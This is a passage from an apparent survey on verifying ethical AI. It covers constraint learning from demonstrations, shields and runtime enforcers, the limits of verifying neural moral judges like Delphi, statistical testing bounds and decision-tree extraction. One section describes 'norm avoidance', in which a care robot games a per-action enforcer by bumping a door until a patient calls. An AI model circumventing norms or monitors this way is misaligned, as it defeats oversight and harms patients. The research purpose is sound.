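| nothing | 4 | (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024 |
| C | 3 | (1/3)⁵ = 1/243 |
| D | 3 | (1/3)⁵ = 1/243 |
| C and D | 2 | (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 |

The learner forbids both C and D because that makes the recordings nearly eight times as likely as the true norm does. A stopping threshold doesn't help. By Scobee and Sastry's measure, the first prohibition improves the fit by 0.29 and the second by 0.41, so any threshold that allows the first also allows the second, including the 0.1 they used. Nothing in the data distinguishes C from D. That would take outside knowledge, such as a library of plausible prohibitions that includes C but not D.

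The chance of forbidding at least one permitted corridor is higher, about 38%, because the trips could equally have missed A or B. That chance falls below 1% only after 15 trips. More trips add a different risk, because the method assumes that every demonstration obeys the norm. If a porter in a hurry uses C even once, the learner can no longer forbid C.

### What demonstrations leave open

More data would settle the question about D, but some ambiguities remain however much behaviour the learner sees. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes inferring constraints from behaviour as an ill-posed problem, because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. Researchers usually prefer the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations, but, as with temporal formulas, it may not be the right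 one.

Different combinations of rewards and constraints can also produce the same behaviour, so learners usually assume the reward is known and look only for the constraint. Inferring the reward first wouldn't avoid the problem, because behaviour alone doesn't determine a reward without further assumptions (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in its setting, behaviour fixes the reward only up to two kinds of change. The first is adding bonuses and penalties that cancel out over a run, apart from an amount set by the starting point. The second is any change to the reward for actions the expert never takes, and those are the actions an ethical prohibition concerns.

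Liu and colleagues also show why it matters whether a learner represents a norm as a ban or as a penalty. Suppose a shortcut through a forbidden place earns 10, a detour earns 9, and the expert always takes the detour. A ban on the place explains this, and so does a penalty of 1.5, which makes the shortcut worth 8.5. A robot with either rule would take the detour, so no test in this building would reveal the difference. In another building, where the detour earns only 8, a robot with the ban still takes the detour, but a robot with the penalty takes the shortcut.

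Even with perfect data, a learner may recover something other than the norm. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who avoids hitting trees. Safe demonstrations never show the car touching a tree, but they also never show it a metre away at full speed, when a crash has become unavoidable. Control engineers call the set of states from which failure is unavoidable a *backward reachable tube*. Qadri and colleagues prove that avoiding the trees and avoiding the tube permit the same best policies, so a learner can't tell from safe demonstrations which constraint the driver is following. They also prove that an idealised learner recovers the tube, provided the demonstrators visit every state outside it, which is far more than five trips past four corridors cover.

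The tube depends on the vehicle as well as the trees. Qadri and colleagues simulated an agile and a less agile car avoiding a round obstacle, with about 200 combinations of start and goal. The learned region roughly matched the tube for each car, and the tube was larger for the less agile one. A constraint learned from a less agile machine is therefore too strict for a more agile one. If a heavy robot needs a metre to stop, a constraint learned from its safe runs will make a light robot keep the same distance from patients, even if it can stop almost at once. A constraint learned from an agile machine transfers well to a less agile one, as long as the less agile one plans far enough ahead.

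The newest method replaces extra data with a different assumption, that the expert would have taken any better run that was allowed. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, note that methods for learning neural constraints come with few theoretical guarantees of recovering the right one, and often need data from unsafe behaviour. Their method learns a model of how the system moves, uses it to generate runs that are close to the demonstrations but would earn more reward, and treats those runs as evidence of what the expert must avoid. In simulation, it recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets. But the inference depends on the assumption about the expert. If a porter walked the long way round to chat with a friend, the robot would learn that the short way is wrong.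 And because the porters' four corridors are equally good, this kind of evidence wouldn't count against either C or D.

### Hard and soft constraints

The constraints so far have been *hard*, meaning that the agent must never break them. A *soft constraint* gives each violation a cost and limits the average total:

expected value of Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ε

Here c is the cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ, γ is a discount as before, and ε is the budget. The constraint is hard if the budget is zero. Liu and colleagues point out that a larger budget allows the agent to incur very high costs if it does so rarely enough.

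Soft constraints suit norms such as keeping noise down on the ward, but they are a poor fit for norms such as respecting a competent patient's refusal, because respecting nineteen patients' refusals does not make up for overriding a twentieth's. Suppose each override counts as 1, each patient refuses once, and the constraint allows an average of up to 0.05 per patient. Ignoring the discount, a robot that overrides one patient in 20 complies fully, and a proof of compliance would be correct.

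Some risk may be unavoidable when actions have uncertain results, and demonstrators may accept some of it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the likelihood method to this case and estimates the demonstrator's tolerance for risk along with the constraint. Someone must then validate the tolerance too, because a hospital might not endorse the tolerance of a tired nurse.

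### Checking an explicit list

If the result is a list of forbidden states and actions in a finite model, a computer can answer several questions about it exactly. One is whether the agent can obey the list at all:

1. Delete every forbidden action.
2. Delete every state that has no actions left, then every action that might lead to a deleted state.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

A policy that never breaks the constraint exists if and only if the starting state survives. The porters' robot passes this check because corridors A and B remain open. It could fail if someone merged lists learned from different people. If a day porter uses only A, the learner forbids B, C and D. If a night porter uses only B, it forbids A, C and D. The merged list then forbids every corridor.

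A search through whatever remains then shows which goals the agent can still reach. Suppose a linen store opens only off C and a patient's room only off D, so the search shows that the robot can reach neither. Someone who knows that the robot must visit this patient will notice that something is wrong with the ban on D, which the five recordings could never have revealed. But the search lists both rooms only as unreachable, so a person has to recognise which of them is a mistake.

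A computer can also calculate exactly how likely a given policy is to break the constraint. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm computes the share of runs that ever enter a given state, which differs from the average number of visits. For a serious violation, people usually want to know the chance that it happens at least once. If a robot makes 100 trips in a week, and each has an independent 1% chance of straying into a forbidden corridor, the average number of violations is one, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

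These answers are exact for the model, but a physical robot moves continuously. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) converts a continuous system into a finite table, infers constraints there, and reports that they transfer well to the original system. Its example is a pendulum with a two-dimensional state. Applying a proof about the table to the original system still requires showing that the table is fine enough, and the number of entries grows rapidly with each added dimension.

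### When the constraint is a neural network

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network so the method would work for complicated robots. The network takes in a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted. Training alternates between teaching an agent to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint and teaching the network to score the expert's runs higher and the agent's lower. A further term in the training objective pushes scores towards 1, which discourages unnecessary prohibitions.

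One of the test robots was a simulated four-legged "ant" whose state is 113 numbers. The true constraint was that its horizontal position must not fall below −3. The trained agents earned about as much reward as the expert and largely respected this limit. Written as an explicit rule, the constraint is a single inequality that a solver could check instantly. The network has to approximate it across all 113 numbers, and nobody can find the inequality by reading the network's weights.

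Having no list also makes the earlier checks much harder. In a small finite model, a computer could run the network on every state and action and record the results. For the ant, even a crude grid with two values for each number would have 2¹¹³ states, or about 10³⁴. Proving properties of the network directly is possible in some cases, but difficult.

The meaning of "forbidden" also becomes less definite. Anwar and colleagues intended to learn hard constraints, but the network's score for an action never quite reaches 1, so every action carries some penalty and no policy can keep its total penalty at zero. They therefore allowed the agent a very small positive total. The score for a whole run is the product of the scores for its steps, so a run of 200 steps that each score 0.99 gets only 0.13. Someone has to choose a cut-off score for violations, and a proof that holds with one cut-off may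 fail with another.

Without a proof, developers have to rely on tests, and counting violations can be misleading. Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned from the ant to two other robots, one of them an ant with two disabled legs. Their method reached the expert's level. Two simpler methods also produced agents with no violations, but those agents earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint, even though breaking it ended the run. The simpler methods had probably forbidden far too much, which developers can't detect by counting violations.

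### Blocking actions instead of proving the agent correct

Many agents choose their actions with neural networks, and it is difficult to prove that a network will obey a constraint, even when the constraint is an explicit list. Researchers can instead leave the agent unverified and put a smaller component, called a *shield*, between it and its environment to keep it from moving into unsafe states. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) reviews work in which researchers construct the shield from temporal logic formulas and an abstract model of the environment. Learned formulas could specify the shield just as hand-written ones do.

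For a list of prohibitions, the deletion procedure above produces a shield that permits only the actions that survived. In the porters' hospital, the shield lets the robot enter A or B but not C or D. As long as the model includes everything that can happen, the robot provably never breaks the constraint or runs out of permitted actions, whatever its own policy is, even a badly trained one.

A *normative supervisor*, introduced by Neufeld and colleagues in 2021, does a similar job for more complicated norms. At each step it translates the current situation and the norms into a logic that handles exceptions, and a theorem prover works out which actions comply. One of Neufeld's examples is a traffic rule that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it's safe. To apply this rule, the supervisor also needs definitions. For example, turning right counts as proceeding,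 and moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

The supervisor only needs a way to determine which facts are true now, whereas a shield needs a model of how the world changes. That makes the supervisor easier to use, but it can't detect whether a permitted action leads to a dead end. When no action complies, it scores the actions by how much of the normative system they violate and recommends the one that violates least. It then guarantees only that the agent picks a minimal violation by the supervisor's scoring, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the agent never violates a norm.

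In the 2022 paper, Neufeld used the supervisor to train an agent rather than to block its actions. The agent played a simplified Pac-Man in which it could raise its score by eating ghosts, but the norms required it to be benevolent. The agent was punished whenever the theorem prover showed that an action broke the norms. Neufeld reports that two training methods led to the same policy, in which Pac-Man leaves the ghosts alone, and that the size of the punishment made no difference. The word "provable" in the paper's title applies to the judgement of each action. Once training ends and the supervisor is removed, there is no proof that the agent will comply in situations it has never met.

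*Runtime enforcement* keeps checking the machine while it operates. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* applies it to a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. A separate program monitors the robot and corrects its behaviour to match nine hand-written SLEEC rules, which people can change without rebuilding the rest of the system. The researchers report that, in simulation and on a real robot, this approach ensured the robot followed the rules and added negligible delay.

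An enforcer that follows a rule exactly also reproduces its flaws. One of the nine rules covers a patient who stops exercising. If she has done fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages her. If it has already encouraged her, it asks how she is, and if she then has a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. So a patient who stops early in pain is encouraged first. The researchers chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they say the robot's main program should handle severe problems. If it doesn't, a robot that follows the rule perfectly will urge an injured patient to continue.

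When a constraint is inferred, the guarantee is likewise that the system complies with the constraint as learned. A shield built from the porters' five trips will always keep the robot out of D, so the robot won't deliver medicine to the patient whose room opens off D. Nobody could detect this mistake from the robot's own records, because it never enters D. If the learner had instead missed the ban on the chapel, the shield would let the robot in, and its log would show no violations. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses demonstrations both to infer a constraint and to train a neural *barrier function*, which a controller can use to steer a continuous system away from the forbidden region. An error in the inferred constraint carries over into the barrier function, which is itself a network that someone would have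 to verify.

Agents can also learn to get around norms that an enforcer applies correctly. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this *norm avoidance* and proposes ways to reduce it, but leaves formal guarantees to future work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for completing its rounds, but may not enter a bedroom at night unless the patient calls. It might learn to bump into the door until she wakes and calls. An enforcer that checks one action at a time will allow this, because no norm forbids bumping into doors and the robot enters only after a call. Inferring the constraint from nurses' behaviour might not help. The learner would forbid entry without a call, because nurses enter only when a patient calls. But if bumping into the door would never have helped a nurse, the learner would have no reason to forbid it just because nurses don't do it.

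## Why do neural moral judges resist verification?

Delphi is a neural moral judge that takes a short description of an action and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". The Allen Institute for AI released it with a public demonstration in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe how they built it. They began with a language model of 11 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. They then trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mainly from educated white Americans.

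Delphi's verdicts matched people's 92.8% of the time on new examples from the same collection, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Delphi's verdicts also change with context. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

Proving something about Delphi would require a method that works on a network of its size, a precise statement of what the network should do, and a description of the sentences that the statement covers. Faster computers would help only with the first requirement.

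### How verifiers handle a network

Many networks consist of units called *ReLUs* (rectified linear units). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once a verifier fixes which units are on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, and solvers can handle such *linear* calculations quickly.

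Suppose a tiny judge receives two numbers between 0 and 1, the patient's competence c and the risk r of accepting her refusal. It has two ReLUs and overrides the refusal if its score is above 0:

score = max(0, r − c) − max(0, c − 0.5)

The hospital wants a proof that the judge never overrides a patient whose competence is at least 0.8. Each of the two units can be on or off, which gives four cases. For these patients, c − 0.5 is at least 0.3, so the second unit is always on and only two cases remain. If the first unit is off, the score is at most −0.3. If it is on, the score is r − 2c + 0.5, which is at most −0.1. The score is negative in both cases, so the property holds. It would fail if the threshold were 0.7, because a patient with c = 0.7 and r = 1 gets a score of 0.1.

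Each unit in a network can be on or off, so each extra unit can double the number of cases to check. The networks in ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, have 300 units each and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that an ordinary solver may end up considering every combination. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) designed a solver that delays splitting a unit into its two cases for as long as possible. Often it never has to split a unit at all, according to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026). This let Katz and colleagues check networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could analyse.

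Newer verifiers first calculate bounds on what each unit can output. In the example, the first unit outputs at most 0.2 and the second at least 0.3, so the score is at most −0.1 and the proof doesn't have to be divided into cases. Sometimes the bounds are too loose, because they allow every unit to take its worst value at once even if no input makes that happen. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits a unit or a range of inputs in two and calculates them again, a strategy called *branch and bound*.

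### What the hardness proof implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. As with SLEEC rules, no known method is fast in every case.

Neural moral judges resist verification because ReLUs can represent logical conditions. Let p, q and r be facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit max(0, 1 − p − q − r) outputs 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise, so it detects any breach of the rule "at least one of p, q and r is true". A network with one such unit per rule can represent a set of rules. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that includes 100 networks of this kind. Each network has two extra units per fact, which rule out inputs between 0 and 1.

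This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. Nor does it show that networks are harder to check in principle than explicit rules, since checking a set of rules can be just as hard in the worst case. In practice, networks are harder to check because they are much larger. GenEth's driving principle has five clauses, while Delphi has 11 billion parameters.

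The result also assumes ReLUs. Language models include steps that multiply computed values together or take exponentials, so fixing which units are on doesn't make the calculation linear. Verifiers have to enclose these nonlinear steps between linear functions, which loosens the bounds.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The 2026 contest is a good guide to current methods. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows some of the networks in the contest.

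| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone remains stable across a range of states |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable across ranges of positions and speeds |
| Image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value shifts by up to 1/255 |
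| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if some or all of the pixels change slightly |

Verifiers' 94% success rate on these problems may not hold for networks in general. Researchers proposed the problems, the competing teams voted on which to include in the main track, and each problem had a time limit. One set used six image classifiers trained specifically to be provably robust. Even on these, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, with a limit of about 17 minutes per property.

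Delphi is a *transformer*, the type of network used in most language models. It has about 80 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16 and about 145,000 times as many as the largest image transformer in the table.

The verifiers also make mistakes. One strong competitor, NeuralSAT, gave 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

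### The missing specification

More computing power would not tell anyone what to prove. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the standard form of a verification problem. For a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, the verifier must show that

for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S.

Engineers can specify both sets for an aircraft adviser. X might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close on the left, and S every piece of advice except a right turn. Distance and direction are among the network's inputs, so a few inequalities can define X.

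Verifying that Delphi never answers "it's okay" to a sentence describing a wrong act would require a formula that covers every such sentence, and nobody has one. A list of keywords wouldn't work, because a rule that Delphi must condemn every sentence containing "genocide" would also make it condemn "preventing genocide". The designers could add exceptions, but a complete list of keywords and exceptions would be a hand-written rule that could replace Delphi.

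People can still specify part of what they want. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to produce 8,094 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and assumed that Delphi should agree with every one. Because the list is finite, running Delphi on every sentence settles whether it meets that requirement for the list, and it didn't. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the sentences, or about 105, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the failures fell to 0.2%, or about 16, so a complete check of one wording doesn't settle how Delphi will respond to another. Extra training on corrected examples reduced the two failure rates to 0.7% and 0.1%.

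Most researchers use agreement with people in place of a specification. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios. Such evaluations, like the ethical Turing test, validate a model on a sample of cases.

Delphi lacks a specification because its input is text, not because it is a neural network. If a network instead took GenEth's five score differences as input and returned the preferable action, a computer could check it on all 18,225 combinations, as it can with the clauses. Someone, or perhaps another network, would still have to work out the scores.

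### A region of numbers is not a set of paraphrases

For image classifiers, verifiers usually prove *local robustness*, meaning the label stays the same for every input close to a given one. This makes sense for images because tiny changes to the pixels leave a picture looking the same. To process a sentence, a network first converts the words into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. A verifier can prove robustness for a small region around the embedding, but that region doesn't correspond to any natural set of sentences.

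The contest's closest equivalents to a moral judge are two sentence classifiers. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other concerns medical questions. For each sentence, the researchers generated rewordings by changing letters and words and by using a language model. A separate network turned each rewording into a point with 30 coordinates. The researchers then took the smallest box containing all these points, and the verifier had to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. With only 128 ReLUs in each classifier, the time limit was just 20 seconds.

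A box in 30 dimensions has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion, and most of the points inside it match no possible sentence. The proof can therefore fail because of a counterexample that no real sentence would produce. Even a successful proof doesn't cover a paraphrase that the researchers didn't generate if its embedding lies outside the box. The proof also applies only to the small classifier, not to the separate network that produces the embeddings.

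Robustness can even be a fault in a moral judge. Delphi rates throwing a ball as okay, throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meat ball as rude. If a box around "killing a bear to save a child" also contained "killing a bear to please a child", a proof of robustness would show that the judge gives both the same verdict, which Delphi's designers would count as an error. Drawing the box correctly requires knowing which small changes matter morally, and the specification lacked that knowledge.

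Checking actual sentences avoids this problem, but there are too many to check them all. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments can receive about 10⁹⁴ different texts that are 20 words or fragments long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that a verifier can cover every text only if the texts follow some pattern that it can analyse as a whole. Sentences of the form "[group] have the right to [right]" are a simple example. The paper also rejects limiting how fast a model's output can change as the embedding changes. Such limits concern distances between embeddings rather than differences between texts, and would prevent the abrupt changes of focus that some reasoning needs.

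Researchers have proved some properties of parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and calculates guaranteed bounds on *attention*, which controls how much each word influences the processing of another. The bounds hold for small regions around particular inputs and cover the first two of the model's 12 layers. This is an advance in scale, but a proof that attention is stable in the early layers doesn't show that the model's final verdict is stable, let alone correct.

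### How neural judges contradict themselves

Tests can expose contradictions even when proofs are infeasible. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) recounts that social media users began posting examples of Delphi's answers almost as soon as it appeared. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". In Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi's designers concede that it struggles with unlawful acts, and say that being in a hurry should never make running a red light acceptable. Jiang and colleagues add that Delphi wrongly calls it normal to eat with the left hand in India, and makes mistakes that people rarely make on queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs".

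Other critics objected to automating moral judgement at all, and wanted researchers to focus on making current language technology transparent and accountable. Jiang and colleagues themselves say that Delphi isn't ready to guide people's everyday ethical decisions.

General-purpose language models have similar problems. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", while people did not. Rewording a question could therefore change those models'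 decisions even when the physical action was the same.

Suppose a model with this bias advises the care robot. It answers "no" to both "Should the robot call a nurse?" and "Should the robot refrain from calling a nurse?", so the robot has advice against both options. MedEthEx's rule also contradicts itself, but anyone can find that fault by reading one clause, which isn't possible with a language model.

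How researchers label the options can also matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models cannot be upheld. This applies to reassuring findings too, since a model might agree with people only because of how researchers presented the options.

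Neural moral judges sometimes give no verdict, and whether they give one can depend on whether the user insists. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally declined to answer, saying that an AI has no moral preferences, but they chose an option when the researchers told them to.

These results show that contradictions occur, but not how often in current models. The models in Cheung and colleagues' studies are several generations old. Newer ones may handle the tested wordings better, though that wouldn't guarantee consistent answers to other wordings.

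### Checking pairs of inputs

Consistency tests are useful because nobody has to know the right verdict. A tester can reverse a question, or reorder or relabel the options, and look for answers that can't both be right. One contradictory pair disproves global consistency, which no number of consistent pairs can prove. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong, since a judge that calls every action acceptable will give the same verdict on every paraphrase.

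Jiang and colleagues built a version of Delphi that runs a check like this before it answers. It works as follows:

1. Generate rewordings of the query and break it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Collect Delphi's verdicts on all of these, along with verdicts from hand-written principles such as "do not kill".
3. Mark the pairs of verdicts that conflict.
4. Use a solver to set aside the verdicts that fit badly with the rest, and derive a final verdict from what remains.

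Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged queries that users had written to make Delphi fail, and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. People can also see which verdicts conflicted and which the solver rejected. But the system starts from scratch for each query, so it doesn't guarantee that its answers to different queries are consistent.

For small networks with numerical inputs, verifiers can also prove properties that relate pairs of inputs. The latest version of the contest's specification language allows a property to refer to several runs of the same network. One group of 50 problems uses this feature to test whether ACAS Xu networks are *monotonic*, meaning that changing an input in one direction never moves the output the wrong way. A verifier could similarly check that a network using GenEth's scores reverses its verdict when the two actions are swapped, and that improving an action never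 makes it less preferable. The form of GenEth's clauses guarantees the second property, but a network would need a new proof each time someone retrained it.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Random testing works on a network of any size. If a judge fails on a proportion p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of running 3,000 tests without a failure would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make that chance smaller. Statisticians then say, after 3,000 tests without a failure, that the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure put the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence. A single failure in 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

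The bound applies only to the kind of case in the tests. If every test labels its options "Case 1" and "Case 2", the bound does not cover questions that use "(A)" and "(B)". It also does not cover questions from users who search for ones the judge gets wrong. The tests must also be independent. Three thousand questions that vary the names in 30 basic scenarios may be little better than 30 tests, and 30 tests without an error show only that the error rate is below about 10%.

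Graders must also recognise the failures. If they miss one in five, 3,000 tests with no reported failures put the failure rate below about 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

Even a valid bound can hide a serious fault, because it averages over all cases. Suppose one question in 2,000 concerns a competent patient who refuses treatment, and the judge gets every one of these wrong. Its overall failure rate is 0.05%, and it has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. Testers who are worried about refusals should test 3,000 refusals separately, but this helps only with dangers they have already thought of. A rate below 0.1% also still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, each checked against a human judgement.

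### Can learning theory make a moral agent provable?

Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-up Learning Frameworks*, argue that a machine that learns morality from examples can still be provably moral. They accept that an action can be proved moral only relative to some ethical theory. They also argue that machines shouldn't have to meet standards that people don't meet, so a small rate of error is acceptable. One weakness of that comparison is that a thousand copies of one robot will all make the same mistake, whereas a hospital's nurses make different ones.

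Their main argument uses a result from learning theory. A learner chooses one candidate from a set H of possible judges. To be sure, with probability 1 − δ, that its error rate is at most ε, it needs a number of cases m such that

m ≥ (ln|H| − ln δ) / ε

where |H| is the number of candidates and ln is the natural logarithm. A bad judge, one with an error rate above ε, has at most a (1 − ε)ᵐ chance of agreeing with all m cases by luck. With more candidates, there are more chances for a bad one to get lucky, so the learner needs more cases.

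The table's figures come from the formula with ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%. For GenEth, the calculation counts every combination of minimums that five clauses could have, and for Delphi, it assumes that each parameter takes one of 65,536 values.

| What the learner chooses from | ln\|H\| | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One finished judge | 0 | 3,000 |
| All five-clause driving principles | 49 | 52,000 |
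| All networks of Delphi's size | 120 billion | 120 trillion |

The first row is the same calculation as the 3,000 clean tests, since testing a finished judge involves only one candidate. For a network like Delphi, the formula requires about 70 million times as many judgements as its designers had. Networks often learn well from far fewer cases than that, but the formula then provides no guarantee. Testing the finished network provides the same kind of guarantee with only 3,000 cases. The formula doesn't support GenEth's principle either, because six cases are far too few and the Andersons didn't choose them at random. The difference is that people can check GenEth's principle directly.

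The theorem also has assumptions that are hard to meet in ethics. The cases must be a random sample of the situations the agent will face, and some candidate must agree with every label. Shaw and colleagues assume that the training cases describe morally optimal behaviour, but if the labels come from prejudiced people, the theorem implies that the agent will probably share their prejudice. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable set of candidates and enough cases may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand.

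They therefore suggest testing instead whether a group of agents that learn from each other will settle on the same principles. Each agent repeatedly adjusts its views towards those of the agents it communicates with, and a theorem guarantees that they will converge if they communicate often enough. But the principles they agree on may still be wrong. Suppose nine robots always override refusals and one never does. If they all give each other equal weight, they will settle on overriding 90% of the time.

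Shaw and colleagues refine this by having each agent give more weight to agents it trusts, so that societies with different morals can keep their own principles. An agent's trust depends on whether others act morally by its own current standards. The nine robots might therefore learn to ignore the tenth, which would make their shared mistake harder to correct. Shaw and colleagues expect agents that start from human data to stay within the range of human morality, but they don't prove it.

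Shaw and colleagues' last proposal is a consistency check inside the network. A program would attach a logical sentence to each unit, describing roughly when it is active, and flag any layer whose sentences can't all be true. The agent would then have to change or drop one of the conflicting principles. Shaw and colleagues concede that a large network has too many units to check after every update, and they had not yet built the checker. Even a working checker would test the sentences instead of the network, so its results would be only as reliable as the sentences' descriptions of the units.

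## Can checkable rules be drawn out of a neural judge?

If a neural judge is too large to verify, people can try to extract simpler rules that give the same verdicts, and verify those instead. The usual measure of success is *fidelity*, how often the extracted rules and the judge agree.

Suppose a network makes 10,000 decisions for the care robot, and an extracted rule matches it on 98% of them. A solver then proves that the rule never overrides a competent patient. The proof doesn't cover what the network does in the other 200 cases. If 150 of the 10,000 decisions concern competent patients who refuse treatment, the network could override the patient in every one, and the rule could still have 98% fidelity.

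People can examine those 200 cases because they know where the rule and the network disagreed, but they can't do this for decisions the robot hasn't made yet. If the rule replaces the network instead, the proof covers every decision, but whatever the network did better than the rule is lost.

### Extracting a decision tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an extraction method called VIPER. It turns a network that chooses actions into a *decision tree*, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the patient's competence at least 0.8?" and ends in an action. Each path through the tree amounts to a few inequalities, which a solver can handle easily. VIPER works as follows:

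1. Let the network act, and record each situation it meets and what it does there.
2. Give each situation a weight, equal to the reward that the worst available action would lose compared with the network's choice.
3. Train a tree on a sample drawn according to these weights.
4. Let the tree act, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree meets.
5. Add these records to the earlier ones, repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, and keep the best tree.

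Step 4 is needed because a tree's mistakes lead it into situations that the network would never have reached. The weights keep the tree small by emphasizing the decisions that matter. To play the video game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and actions), while an earlier method without weights needed 7,967. However, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

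The weights could cause problems for a moral judge because they come from the network's own estimates of reward. If the network estimates a reward of 10 for its best action and −90 for its worst, the situation gets a weight of 100. If it has wrongly learned that overriding a refusal carries no penalty, situations involving refusals may get a weight near zero. The tree would then be least faithful to the network in the cases an ethicist would most want to examine.

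Bastani and colleagues proved four properties of their trees.

| Task | Nodes | What they proved | Limits of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simplified Pong, with a wall instead of an opponent | 31, before a repair | The player never misses the ball | No friction, perfect bounces and a minimum vertical speed |
| Balancing a pole on a cart that moves right | 3 | The pole stays close to upright | The first ten steps, with simplified physics |
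| Balancing a pole on a cart that stays put | 3 | The cart and pole settle back to rest after a small disturbance | Simplified physics |
| The original Pong | 769 | Small changes in the situation don't change the move | Five chosen situations |

For the original Pong, the checks took less than three seconds for each of the five situations. Reluplex, the network verifier described earlier, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes to check a network on four of them and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

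The simplified Pong shows why a proof about the tree isn't a proof about the network. Both had perfect scores in 50 test games, but the solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree makes the paddle swing back and forth, and the paddle may miss the ball. The network didn't have this fault. Bastani and colleagues fixed the tree by adding a question at the top, then proved that the repaired tree never loses. They point out that the network could still have other faults, which they had no way of finding.

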